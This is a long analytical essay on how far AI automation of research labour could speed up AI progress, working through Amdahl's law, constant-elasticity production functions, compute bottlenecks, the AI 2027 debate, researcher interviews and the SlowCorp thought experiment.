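The sceptical commenter also argued that AI companies are so rich that, if engineering were really what held them back, they would already have hired enough engineers to fix the problem. The opponent answered that no company can hire good engineers who work around the clock at ten times human speed for almost nothing. This answer seems right, since more workers are a poor substitute for faster ones. It shows that faster engineering would be valuable, but not that engineering takes up 97% of the time.

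The exception is most plausible if quick experiments save people thinking as well as typing. A researcher who can test 20 ideas in the time one used to take can choose among them less carefully. Newman's fastest scenario for AI progress works partly in this way. Human creativity still limits progress for a while, but AI tools let researchers run so many experiments that some lead to discoveries by chance. The sceptic doubted that this would go very far, because techniques that work in small experiments often fail in large models, and large experiments are expensive however quickly someone can write the code. The interviews suggest that, without such a change in how researchers work, fast implementation could plausibly produce a two- or threefold speedup but is very unlikely to produce a 30-fold one.

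### What AIs at 3x and 10x might be like

Greenblatt described two lower levels in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. One is a 3x AI, which gives a labour speedup of 3. It would generally seem about as smart as an engineer in the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires, but it would know far more, work very fast, keep trying for longer and be better at sorting out software problems by itself. It would also look really dumb in some ways and sometimes do very stupid things. Part of the speedup would come from people working closely with the AI, as in a code editor with a fairly independent assistant, and part from longer tasks that the AI did alone, asking a person for help when needed.

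A 10x AI would seem as smart as the median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic. It would keep the 3x AI's advantages in knowledge and speed, some of them increased, but would still be somewhat less robust than a person. Greenblatt also guessed that the 3x AI could manage tasks that take a person 4 hours of work, and the 10x AI tasks that take 2 days, with three question marks after each figure.

If AI did its tasks instantly and the mix of work stayed the same, it would have to do two thirds of the old work for a speedup of 3, and nine tenths for a speedup of 10. That is a lot to expect of an AI that seems like a weak junior engineer, since people have to tell junior engineers what to do and review the result. If instructing and reviewing the AI meant that each task went only ten times faster, a speedup of 3 would require it to do 74% of the old work.

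One reader commented on the essay that OpenAI's o3 model plausibly already seemed as smart as a 60th-percentile junior hire at Google, well above the sketch of a 3x AI. Yet in 2026, when Anthropic's staff had much stronger models, Kwa estimated from the amount of code they merged a speedup of only about 2.8x. An AI can evidently seem smart enough for a given speedup long before it saves that many hours, so the sketches are a poor way to estimate a speedup.

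Greenblatt guessed that AIs good enough to make human help irrelevant would give a speedup of "perhaps" more than 30. In Amdahl's formula, *p* is then 100% and *S* equals *s*. AIs that did everything at five times human speed would give a speedup of only 5, while a team whose people still did a sixtieth of the old work could in principle go nearly 60 times faster. The arithmetic therefore doesn't make 30 the point at which people become unnecessary.

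### Shares of code and shares of tasks

If AI instantly did the work that used to take 90% of the hours, the speedup would be 10-fold. An AI that writes 90% of the code saves much less time, because coding is only part of the work. DX's *The gap between developers' ideal and actual workdays*, a newsletter summary of a study, reports that software developers spend about 11% of their week coding, 9% debugging, 12% on communication and meetings, 6% designing systems and 5% reviewing code. If AI instantly wrote 90% of these developers' code and changed nothing else, they would be 1.11 times as fast. Instant coding and debugging would make them 1.25 times as fast. AI researchers may well spend more of their time on code, but even if it took up half their week, instantly writing 90% of it would make them only 1.8 times as fast.

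A company that reports that AI writes 90% of its code is also counting low-value code that nobody would have written by hand. That code raises the AI's share without replacing any of the hours people used to spend coding. Redwood Research gave this as its reason for guessing a gain of less than twofold.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* presents Gustafson's law, from 1988, as the counterpoint to Amdahl's law. It rests on the observation that people who get more processors often take on more work in the same time instead of finishing the old work sooner. Agents can likewise do much more routine work in a day, but a team that does 30 times as much of it may still need nearly as long as before to reach a new idea.

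The share of tasks automated has a different weakness, because it gives a five-minute job the same weight as a job that takes all week. Suppose a researcher's 40-hour week consists of nine tasks that take 2 hours each and one, working out why a model behaves as it does, that takes 22. An AI that does the nine short tasks instantly has automated 90% of the tasks but 45% of the hours, which makes the researcher 1.8 times as fast.

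### What the remaining 3% is for

Even an accurate figure of 97% doesn't show whether the work could continue without people. Suppose people in two laboratories still do 16 minutes of the old day's work, and an AI does the rest instantly. In one, they spend the time writing updates that the AI could write almost as well. In the other, they choose the next experiment, which the AI can't do at all. The formula gives a speedup of 30 for both. Under the removal test, the first laboratory would carry on almost unchanged without its staff, while the second would stop after finishing the experiments it had already planned.

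The formula also assumes that research will go on needing the same kinds of work in the same proportions. For the team of four whose coding became nine times faster, it therefore gives 1.8, the speedup on their old week, rather than their labour speedup of 3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general limit on how much research is possible when AI does a share α of the tasks and has unlimited compute:

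*L*(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here *L* is the human labour available, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, it can't make up for it at all, and the limit is *L*/(1 − α), as in Amdahl's law. When σ is 0.5, AI needs to do only about 82% of the tasks, rather than 97%, to make a 30-fold speedup possible.

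## Economic models: when automating part of the work is enough

Research teams change their mix of work when some tasks become easier, whereas Amdahl's law assumes the mix is fixed. When code takes almost no effort to write, a researcher may build both versions of an idea instead of spending an afternoon deciding between them.

Economists describe how far such changes can go with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of different kinds of work into one amount of output. Kwa applied a standard one, the constant-elasticity function, to researchers whose coding gets faster. It gives this labour speedup:

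*U* = [*β* · *g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(σ − 1))

*U* is the labour speedup. *β* is the share of their time that people spent, before AI, on the work that AI speeds up, and *g* is the factor by which AI increases the amount of that work a person does in an hour. σ is the elasticity of substitution. Kwa compares types of work with a low σ to left and right shoes, and those with a high σ to butter and margarine. The formula assumes that the rest of the work doesn't speed up and that people divide their time optimally both before and after AI.

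When σ is 0, the formula becomes 1/((1 − *β*) + *β*/*g*), which is Amdahl's law with different letters. When σ is 1, the exponent would require dividing by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches *g*^*β*. The square-root rule for the team of four was this case, with *β* equal to a half. Their coding became nine times faster, and other values of σ would have led them to spend their week quite differently:

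| σ | Labour speedup | Share of hours on coding | Code, compared with before | Other work, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 25% | 4.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 3 | 50% | 9 times | the same |
| 2 | 5 | 90% | 16.2 times | a fifth |

At σ = 0 the extra code is useless without more of everything else, so the team moves most of its coding hours to other work. At σ = 2 the team almost stops doing the other work. If a company's timesheets show that people spend a smaller share of their hours on coding than before agents arrived, σ is probably below 1. Kwa argues that σ is at least 0.5, based on the amount of code Anthropic's staff merge.

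The speedup still has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1. If AI does half the old work instantly, the speedup can't exceed 2 at σ = 0, 4 at σ = 0.5 or 32 at σ = 0.8. When σ is 1 or higher, there is no ceiling, and a fast enough AI could produce a 30-fold speedup by doing any share of the work, though the speed required may be impractically high. At σ = 1, reaching a 30-fold speedup requires the AI to work about 44 times as fast as people if it takes over 90% of the work, and 900 times as fast if it takes over half.

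| σ | Share needed for a 30-fold speedup if AI is instant | If AI is 100 times faster | If AI is 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% | 97.6% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 49% | 82% | 100% |
| 1 | Any share | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | Any share | 29% | 100% |

The last column has the same value in every row because *U* is a kind of average of *g* and 1. However well the kinds of work substitute for each other, the whole can't go faster than its fastest part. Substitution matters a great deal if AI does its share hundreds of times faster than people, but much less if AI is only ten times faster. For example, an AI that does 90% of the work ten times as fast gives a speedup of 5.3 at σ = 0 and 7.9 at σ = 1.

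The formula's weakest assumption is that σ stays the same however far the mix of work shifts. An extra experiment may well save a researcher some careful thought, but may no longer do so after a thousand others. So an estimate of σ from a period when coding became a few times faster is a poor guide to what would happen if it became a hundred times faster.

### Two interchangeable lines of research

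Greenblatt gave the simplest example of partial automation being enough, in reply to a claim that AI would have to automate at least 90% of researchers' work to make them ten times as productive. Suppose researchers divide their time equally between two lines of research whose results are equally useful. AI speeds up the first line 30 times and doesn't help with the second. Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.9 times, because it assumes that the second half of the work must still be done. But if the results are perfectly interchangeable and the first line doesn't run short of ideas, everyone can switch to it and research goes 30 times faster.

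Greenblatt said only that the gain could be more than tenfold, depending on how quickly returns diminish. If doubling the results within each line takes four times the effort, the team does best by spending 97% of its time on the first line, and its total results rise about 3.9-fold. To match that without AI, people would have to work 15.5 times as fast, since they would face diminishing returns too. This is the labour speedup the formula gives at σ = 2. In practice, Greenblatt expected this kind of specialisation to make roughly a twofold difference. Newman, whose essay they were discussing, agreed that it would have some effect.

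Whether AI does nearly all the work in this example depends on which work one counts. Even if it does 29/30 of the first line by itself, that is only 48% of the researchers' original work, though it is about 97% of their work after they have all moved to the first line.

A similar result holds for any labour speedup of 30, whatever σ is. The speedup on current work is at least as large as the labour speedup, so people spend at most a thirtieth of the hours their current work would have taken without AI. The claim that a 30-fold speedup requires AI to do nearly all the work is therefore correct for the work done after the change, measured in hours, but can be badly wrong for the work done before it.

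The AI in the example might still fail the removal test. A person has to do the last thirtieth of the work in the first line of research, and if that line stopped producing results, the AI couldn't help with the second.

### Bottlenecks and weak links

Economists who study bottlenecks have used the same kind of formula to argue that even extremely capable AI may not speed up research much. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory that spends a fixed budget in whatever way produces the fastest progress. The laboratory can pay people to do any research task, or use machines for the tasks that machines can do. "Machines" includes microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI.

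Jones's main example assumes bottlenecks equivalent in strength to σ = 0.5, with a third of the budget spent on things other than labour and people doing half the tasks. The table gives his results and what the same model would give if no kind of work could substitute for another.

| Change | Progress at σ = 0.5 | Progress at σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at everything they already do | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
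| The same, but only for half of the non-labour work | 1.44 times | 1.2 times |
| Machines take over all human tasks, at their present productivity | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| Infinitely productive machines also take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times | 2 times |
| Infinitely productive machines also take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times | 15 times |

Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. For research to become ten times faster, AI must take over about half of the human tasks, even if it is infinitely good at them. If it takes over 60%, it needs to be about 100 times as productive as present machines, and at 80% about ten times is enough. By Jones's calculation, the future "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Amodei has described would not make research ten times faster in a field where more than half of the human tasks can't be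 done on a computer. Jones expects much larger gains in pure mathematics or software design than in drug development or particle physics.

These results still allow partial automation to speed up research a great deal. For a 30-fold acceleration, Jones's formula requires infinitely productive machines to take over about 73% of human tasks. Adding the third of the budget already spent on machines brings the total to 82% of spending, the same figure as before. The model can be cited to support both the claim that bottlenecks will hold AI back and the claim that AI needn't automate everything.

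Much therefore depends on whether 0.5 is the right value. Jones takes it from a study he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated the strength of bottlenecks separately in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It found bottlenecks in every field, with a median value of about 0.5. But the study compared teams of different people, so it measured how far a strong colleague makes up for a weak one. That may be a poor guide to how far cheap experiments make up for scarce ideas, although Jones thinks the same principles apply.

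He also notes that inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is weaker evidence for a low σ than it seems, because a small *β* would have the same effect. If economists had spent 1% of their time inverting matrices, doing it ten million times faster would have made them less than 20% more productive even at σ = 1.

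Jones equates his main example with Amdahl's law, which is misleading. If one of two equally important inputs becomes unlimited and people keep putting the same effort into the other, output doubles, as Amdahl's law predicts. But the people who used to produce the first input are now free to help with the second, and once they do, output quadruples.

All these multiples apply at the moment AI improves. If discoveries get harder as a field advances, as Jones thinks the evidence suggests, later gains will be smaller. He also points out that the wider economy has its own bottlenecks, so a tenfold acceleration of research in some fields need not make the economy grow ten times as fast.

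In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) study those wider bottlenecks, which they call weak links. In their model of the US economy, people and machines can replace each other within a task, but tasks can't easily replace one another, so total output stays finite even if output on most tasks is unlimited. Machines improve much faster than people do, so growth comes largely from handing more tasks to machines. The model implies that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have had almost no productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as quickly as they did.

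Charles Jones and Tonetti then let AI automate both production and research. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but by 2040 output is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and by 2060 only 19% higher. It makes little difference over that period whether the economy eventually automates everything or always leaves a few tasks to people.

The paper is labeled very preliminary, with a warning that the numbers will change. Its least reliable input is the past rate of automation, which was estimated by asking ChatGPT. Someone who expects AI to take over most office work within a few years could accept everything the paper says about weak links and still reject the 4%, because the model's pace of automation is based on history. The result also covers farms, factories and hospitals, so AI research could go many times faster for years before the speedup showed up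 in a figure like this.

### AI 2027 and Amdahl's law

Similar questions arose in a dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Its forecast estimated that AI progress would be 5 times faster with a superhuman coder, 25 times faster with a superhuman AI researcher, 250 times faster with a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 times faster with an AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Newman objected that such speedups require AI to accelerate nearly every detail of the work. He wrote that AI companies also have to clean data, design evaluations and manage training runs, and that Amdahl's law often starts to matter even when people try only to double the speed of a process.

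The scenario had already addressed this objection with the example of an AI that was far better than people at choosing experiments and worse at carrying them out. If progress equals the number of experiments multiplied by their average value, better choices could more than double the rate of progress, even if implementation took up half of researchers' time and got no faster. Newman replied that AI R&D consists of many different activities and that progress isn't just their product. He added that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire long after it can implement them. That criticism seems fair, since an AI that was good at implementation and poor at choosing would run into the limit he described.

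Greenblatt replied in the comments that Newman had misread the milestones. Each milestone refers to the AI's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman AI researcher must outdo human researchers at whatever task would otherwise slow the work down, so by definition no such task remains. He compared this to copying the 1,000 best mathematicians a billion times each and running the copies at 1,000 times human speed. Mathematics also involves many kinds of work, but the copies could do all of them, and he expected progress to be more than 1,000 times faster.

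Newman tried to illustrate the problem with an example in which AI R&D has 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload, and AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40 and little or no better at ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster. Greenblatt replied that an AI only as good as people at those ten could still do them 30 times faster, which raises the limit to 3,000 times. Newman was mainly worried about AIs whose work on some tasks would be too poor to use at any speed. Greenblatt answered that such an AI isn't yet a superhuman AI researcher. One of the scenario's authors allowed that a superhuman AI researcher might be worse than people at a few activities, but not by much.

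In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew the objection as he had first stated it. He also noted that under the broader definition, a superhuman AI researcher may take longer to build because it must have no important weakness. Greenblatt thought it would probably have to beat people at basically everything except vision. Such a milestone nearly requires that research could continue without people, so the large speedups associated with it are not evidence that partial automation would be enough.

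The superhuman coder is different because it only has to do engineering. Greenblatt acknowledged that Newman's point applied there, though he doubted that it would change the overall forecast much. The forecast required this AI to do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. If engineering as a whole became 30 times faster, then under the constant-elasticity formula, a labour speedup of 5 would require engineering to have previously taken up 83% of researchers' time at σ = 0, 68% at σ = 0.5 and 47% at σ = 1. A progress speedup of 5 would require a larger share, because progress also depends on compute.

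Newman still had doubts. He wanted to know how fast AI was improving at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and to see a list of everything that goes into making a new model. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, gave a reason to think AI would have fewer gaps in its abilities than Newman expected. He argued that a coding project that takes a person months is also vague and hard to check along the way, so an AI that had mastered such projects should already have many of the skills that messier work requires.

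### Delegation and review

The labour speedup can't exceed *g*, so the time people spend instructing AIs and checking their work also limits the speedup. Newman doubted that people could do this quickly enough for a tenfold gain.

He was responding to a comparison Greenblatt had made in an earlier discussion. Greenblatt had imagined junior employees who cost almost nothing, worked ten times as fast, never stopped and were available in any number. They would write software, monitor experiments, fix them, make them cheaper to run and help interpret the results. Greenblatt thought it quite plausible that this would make research labour ten times as productive.

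Newman asked whether making up tasks and evaluating the results would overwhelm researchers. As a senior developer, he had often found junior colleagues very helpful, but managing them had also often taken longer than doing the job himself. He didn't think any team he had led as its only technical leader had produced more than about five times what he could alone, even when many of its members were senior. He also suspected that someone who only delegates would lose the close contact with the work that good judgement depends on.

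Greenblatt said that his experience was similar but that AIs have advantages over junior staff. People would put up with much more trouble from assistants who worked ten times as fast and around the clock. With enough copies, they could accept only the best work and have the AIs do more to understand the problem first. They could also train one AI for a month at ten times human speed, then copy it, and every copy would have ten months of experience. In the comments on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, he added that the word "junior" had misled people. He had in mind something closer to the median engineer at an AI company, with passable judgement about experiments, who would need help less often.

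Faster AI work doesn't shorten human review. If a person needs an hour to check work that would have taken them eight hours to do, the gain is at most eightfold, even if the AI finishes in a second. Copying a trained AI does save people time, because they explain the background once instead of to each new colleague. An AI with better judgement also saves time, because people make fewer of the decisions.

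Newman conceded that his experience might not apply to AI research. On his projects, mediocre code stayed in the product and caused trouble for years, so he had to work with its author until it was good enough. Code for an experiment may only need to show whether an idea is promising. Greenblatt agreed that this difference probably mattered somewhat but was unsure how much. Experimental code still needs review, but reviewing it takes less work.

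Some work may need very little supervision. Greenblatt expected that 15 minutes of advice a day would help agents on very large software projects. If that were all the agents needed, one person could supervise 32 such projects in an eight-hour day. But he was writing about projects whose results are easy to verify, and Newman's objection is weakest for those.

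## From faster researchers to faster AI progress: models and interviews

If AI made a company's researchers 30 times as productive, the company's models would not improve 30 times as fast, because progress also depends on compute. A "30-fold speedup" could refer to researchers' labour, algorithmic progress, or AI progress as a whole, and the labour figure may be several times larger than the other two.

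### Greenblatt's formula

In Redwood Research's essay on Anthropic's productivity survey, Greenblatt gives a rough way to convert between these figures. Algorithmic progress means finding ways to get better models out of the same compute. He guesses that its pace, compared with the pace without AI help, is

*G* = *X*^0.55 · *C*^0.45

Here *X* is the labour speedup and *C* is the factor by which compute for experiments increases. If both triple, algorithmic progress triples. If AI only makes the staff more productive, *C* stays at 1. The formula is the constant-elasticity function with σ equal to 1, applied to labour and compute instead of two kinds of labour.

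Greenblatt also guesses that algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the other third. If algorithmic progress goes *G* times as fast, overall progress therefore goes ⅔*G* + ⅓ times as fast. A labour speedup of 4 makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress takes a labour speedup of about 5.3.

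With a labour speedup of 30, algorithmic progress is 6.5 times faster and overall progress is 4.7 times faster. A 30-fold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress would require a labour speedup of nearly 500, and the same increase for overall progress would require about 1,000.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. He considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, with compute making up the rest, and the choice matters a great deal:

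| Labour exponent | Overall progress at 4x labour | Algorithmic progress at 30x labour | Overall progress at 30x labour | Labour speedup that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 2.8x | 2.2x | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.75x | 6.5x | 4.7x | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 10.8x | 7.5x | 3.7 |

He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30 times, so the figures of 500 and 1,000 are extrapolations. If labour can't keep making up for scarce compute, even an unlimited amount of labour may not be enough.

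The two-thirds share is uncertain too. Adding *G* to the contribution from larger training runs assumes that better algorithms would be just as useful if training runs stopped growing, but some improvements work much better in large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

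Other forecasters think doubling overall progress takes a larger labour speedup than Greenblatt does. By Greenblatt's reading, the AI Futures Project's model requires a speedup of about 8. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain, and the company estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times as much. If the fourfold gain was a labour speedup, doubling would take a speedup of 40, which in Greenblatt's formula would make progress more than five times faster. With his two-thirds share, the exponent would have to be 0.44 to match the AI Futures Project's figure and 0.25 to match Anthropic's. Greenblatt allows that Anthropic may only have meant that its survey would show a 40-fold gain by the time progress doubled, in which case the exponent can't be inferred from its estimate.

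### Estimating the exponent from spending

Economists often estimate such exponents from how companies divide their spending. If an extra dollar spent on staff produced more progress than an extra dollar spent on chips, a sensible company would move money from chips to staff until an extra dollar produced the same progress on either. Labour's share of spending then equals the labour exponent. Cunningham and colleagues explain this reasoning and cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training models. With an exponent of one third, a labour speedup of 30 makes overall progress only 2.4 times faster.

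*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a labour exponent of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of R&D spending in general. That is reasonable for technology as a whole but probably too high for AI research, which uses unusually large amounts of compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker treat compute as the only input that matters, so their labour exponent is effectively zero. They assume this because they find it plausible and it simplifies their model.

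The salary share probably understates the exponent that Greenblatt's formula needs, because salaries buy extra headcount and the exponent applies to speed. Suppose extra headcount is worth only its square root in speed, as it was for the team of four. An exponent of 0.55 for speed then means an exponent of 0.275 for headcount. A company that balanced its spending would put 0.275/(0.275 + 0.45), or 38%, into salaries. An observed share of around a third is therefore compatible with Greenblatt's 0.55.

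### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, published *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times faster. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have extra compute to run the copies.

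The company in this scenario has 900 times as much cognitive labour and no longer needs its researchers. The interviewees nevertheless guessed that AI progress would be only about 2 to 20 times faster. Their individual answers varied with the period they were considering:

| Researcher | Normal progress, and how long it would take with the copies | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5x; 2–2.5x; 3x |
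| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3x |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20x |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10x; 2.5–3.3x |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3x; 5–10x |

Most of the five thought that waiting for experiments to run would be the main limit on progress. One said there was already a backlog of experiments, so extra thinking would not speed up progress enormously. They disagreed widely about how much more the copies could learn from the same chips. Estimates of the gain from bug-free experiments ranged from 5% to fivefold, partly because some counted running an experiment on the wrong question as a bug. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold.

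Small experiments need little compute and are often limited mainly by coding time, so fast AI workers could run far more of them. But a technique that fails in a small model may succeed in a large one. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide training. It works with GPT-3 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2.

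Greenblatt's formula gives a similar range. If 30 copies count as √30 and each is 30 times faster, the labour speedup is about 164. Overall progress is then 11 times faster with a labour exponent of 0.55, 3.4 times faster with 0.3, and 24 times faster with 0.7. This is only weak support for the formula, since 164 is far above the level at which Greenblatt trusts it.

The interviews don't narrow the range much either. Forethought found the five researchers through its interviewers' professional networks, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect rapid progress. They were also guessing about AIs with exactly human skills, before the first reasoning models came out. Their reasons are more informative than their estimates. People who had run experiments at these companies expected compute to become the main constraint, even if a company had all the skilled labour it wanted.

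### SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp

The interviewees had to imagine a company far outside their experience. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, also consider the opposite case, a company whose researchers are much slower than today's. They compare three companies, each with the same total compute:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
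|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

SlowCorp's staff get a week instead of a year, which represents people working about 50 times slower. AutomatedCorp gets 50 years, which represents AIs that work 50 times faster than people. The essay asks readers to ignore side effects of the changed time limits, such as SlowCorp having no time for a long training run.

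Greenblatt expects NormalCorp to match SlowCorp's output in about a tenth of a year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so he expects AutomatedCorp to make algorithmic progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times. Someone who thinks that slower staff would greatly slow a company's progress but faster staff would barely help must explain why today's researchers happen to work at the speed where further gains stop mattering. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who have as much compute as we do but whose researchers are 50 times slower. These aliens could use the same argument to conclude, wrongly, that researchers as fast as humans would barely help them.

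The estimate of 20 fits Greenblatt's later formula. The essay assumes a harsh penalty for adding researchers, so having 50 times as many is worth only as much as making them 50^0.3, or about 3.2, times faster. Multiplied by 50, that gives a labour speedup of about 160 and makes algorithmic progress 16 times faster, before counting the gain from better researchers. But the formula and the 20 come largely from the same person's judgement, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

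*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if today's researchers worked ten times slower. In Greenblatt's formula, making researchers ten times slower cuts algorithmic progress to 28% of its present pace, while having a tenth as many cuts it only to about 53%, if headcount enters the formula as its square root.

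Greenblatt and Lifland discuss one reason the two steps might not match. A farm with 100 times less water would grow much less wheat, but 100 times more water on the same land would hardly help. A company that has balanced its spending on staff and chips may be in the same position. They doubt that this matters much, because compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and there was no narrow range in which both staff and compute mattered.

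In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader answered that the history doesn't test the strongest version of the compute argument, which says that researchers run short of experiments nearly as large as the biggest models. Those models grew along with the supply of compute, so the number of such experiments a company could run did not grow. The reader asked whether anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2.

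Greenblatt replied that a company with automated researchers could build a smaller model and run many experiments close to its size. The company might use 1,000 times less training compute, a loss he equated to a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. He thought this was acceptable if research went fast enough. He also pointed out that methods developed on much smaller models, such as the transformer architecture, are still in use.

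Another reader's objection seems more damaging. Much of SlowCorp's trouble would come from having 625,000 chips for each researcher in an industry whose methods developed around a very different ratio. If researchers had always been this slow, companies would have automated their experiments earlier and built training runs that finished in a day. A SlowCorp that had adapted in this way would still be slower than today's companies, but the reader could not guess by how much. AutomatedCorp would have plenty of time to adapt, so the part of SlowCorp's slowdown caused by the mismatch isn't evidence that AutomatedCorp would gain as much. The comparison makes it hard to believe that faster researchers would achieve almost nothing, but it gives little reason to prefer an estimate of 20 to one of 5.

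### How far labour can replace compute

The constant-elasticity function shows what happens if labour and compute are worse substitutes than Greenblatt assumes. With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, algorithmic progress goes faster by a factor of

*G* = [½ + ½ · *X*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses this function to calculate the maximum speedup in software progress. When ρ is −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about 30 times faster. Forethought reports that Epoch AI used −0.4 and that economists' estimates run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum speedup between about 2 and 100 times. Those estimates come from the wider economy and may not apply to AI research.

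| σ | ρ | At 4x labour | At 30x labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.6x | 1.9x | 2x |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 1.8x | 2.9x | 4x |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.8x | 3.2x | 5.7x |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.9x | 4.1x | 32x |
| 1 | 0 | 2x | 5.5x | No ceiling |

The ceilings are lower than those for a team whose coding speeds up, because programmers with less coding to do can move to other work but can't increase the supply of chips. At a labour speedup of 4, all the values of σ give nearly the same result. Data from companies with speedups of that size would therefore be of very little use for predicting how research would go with hundreds of times as much labour.

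Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their data covers 27 company-years at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have bought far more compute per employee. They did, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute.

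Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, assuming that experiments must grow with the largest models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace large experiments at all.

The same data thus support both sides. They are also weak, because the study had no separate figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

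Better judgement about experiments is one way for labour to replace compute. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this effect in *TasteVal*. Human experts and AI models each proposed experiments on eight research problems, and the same coding agent carried them out within 40 hours on a single H100. Using the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was equivalent to having 2.3 times the compute of the best human attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In Greenblatt's formula, 2.3 times the compute makes algorithmic progress about 1.45 times faster. But the tasks give quick feedback and fit on one chip, so they don't show whether judgement can replace experiments on models thousands of times larger.

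### Limits to parallel research

AutomatedCorp also depends on 200,000 researchers all finding useful work at the same time. One reader thought that 1,000 AI research groups might each spend time rediscovering the same 20 insights, 50 times over in total, and considered a tenfold acceleration more likely than a 20-fold one. Greenblatt replied that the AIs would be faster as well as more numerous. By his formula, a 50-fold increase in speed would make algorithmic progress 8.6 times faster even if the additional researchers contributed nothing.

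In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) thinks the usual formulas overstate the benefit of extra researchers. In these formulas, an exponent of 0.3 means that every doubling of the workforce makes it about 23% more effective, however large it already is. He argues that at any given time there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work together. The limit depends on what he calls parallelisation technology, the tools for dividing up research and combining the results, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents.

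New copies of an AI can start with everything the others know and can share code and experiment logs, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain from replacing people with AIs. But copies also think alike, and he suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred Einsteins could have.

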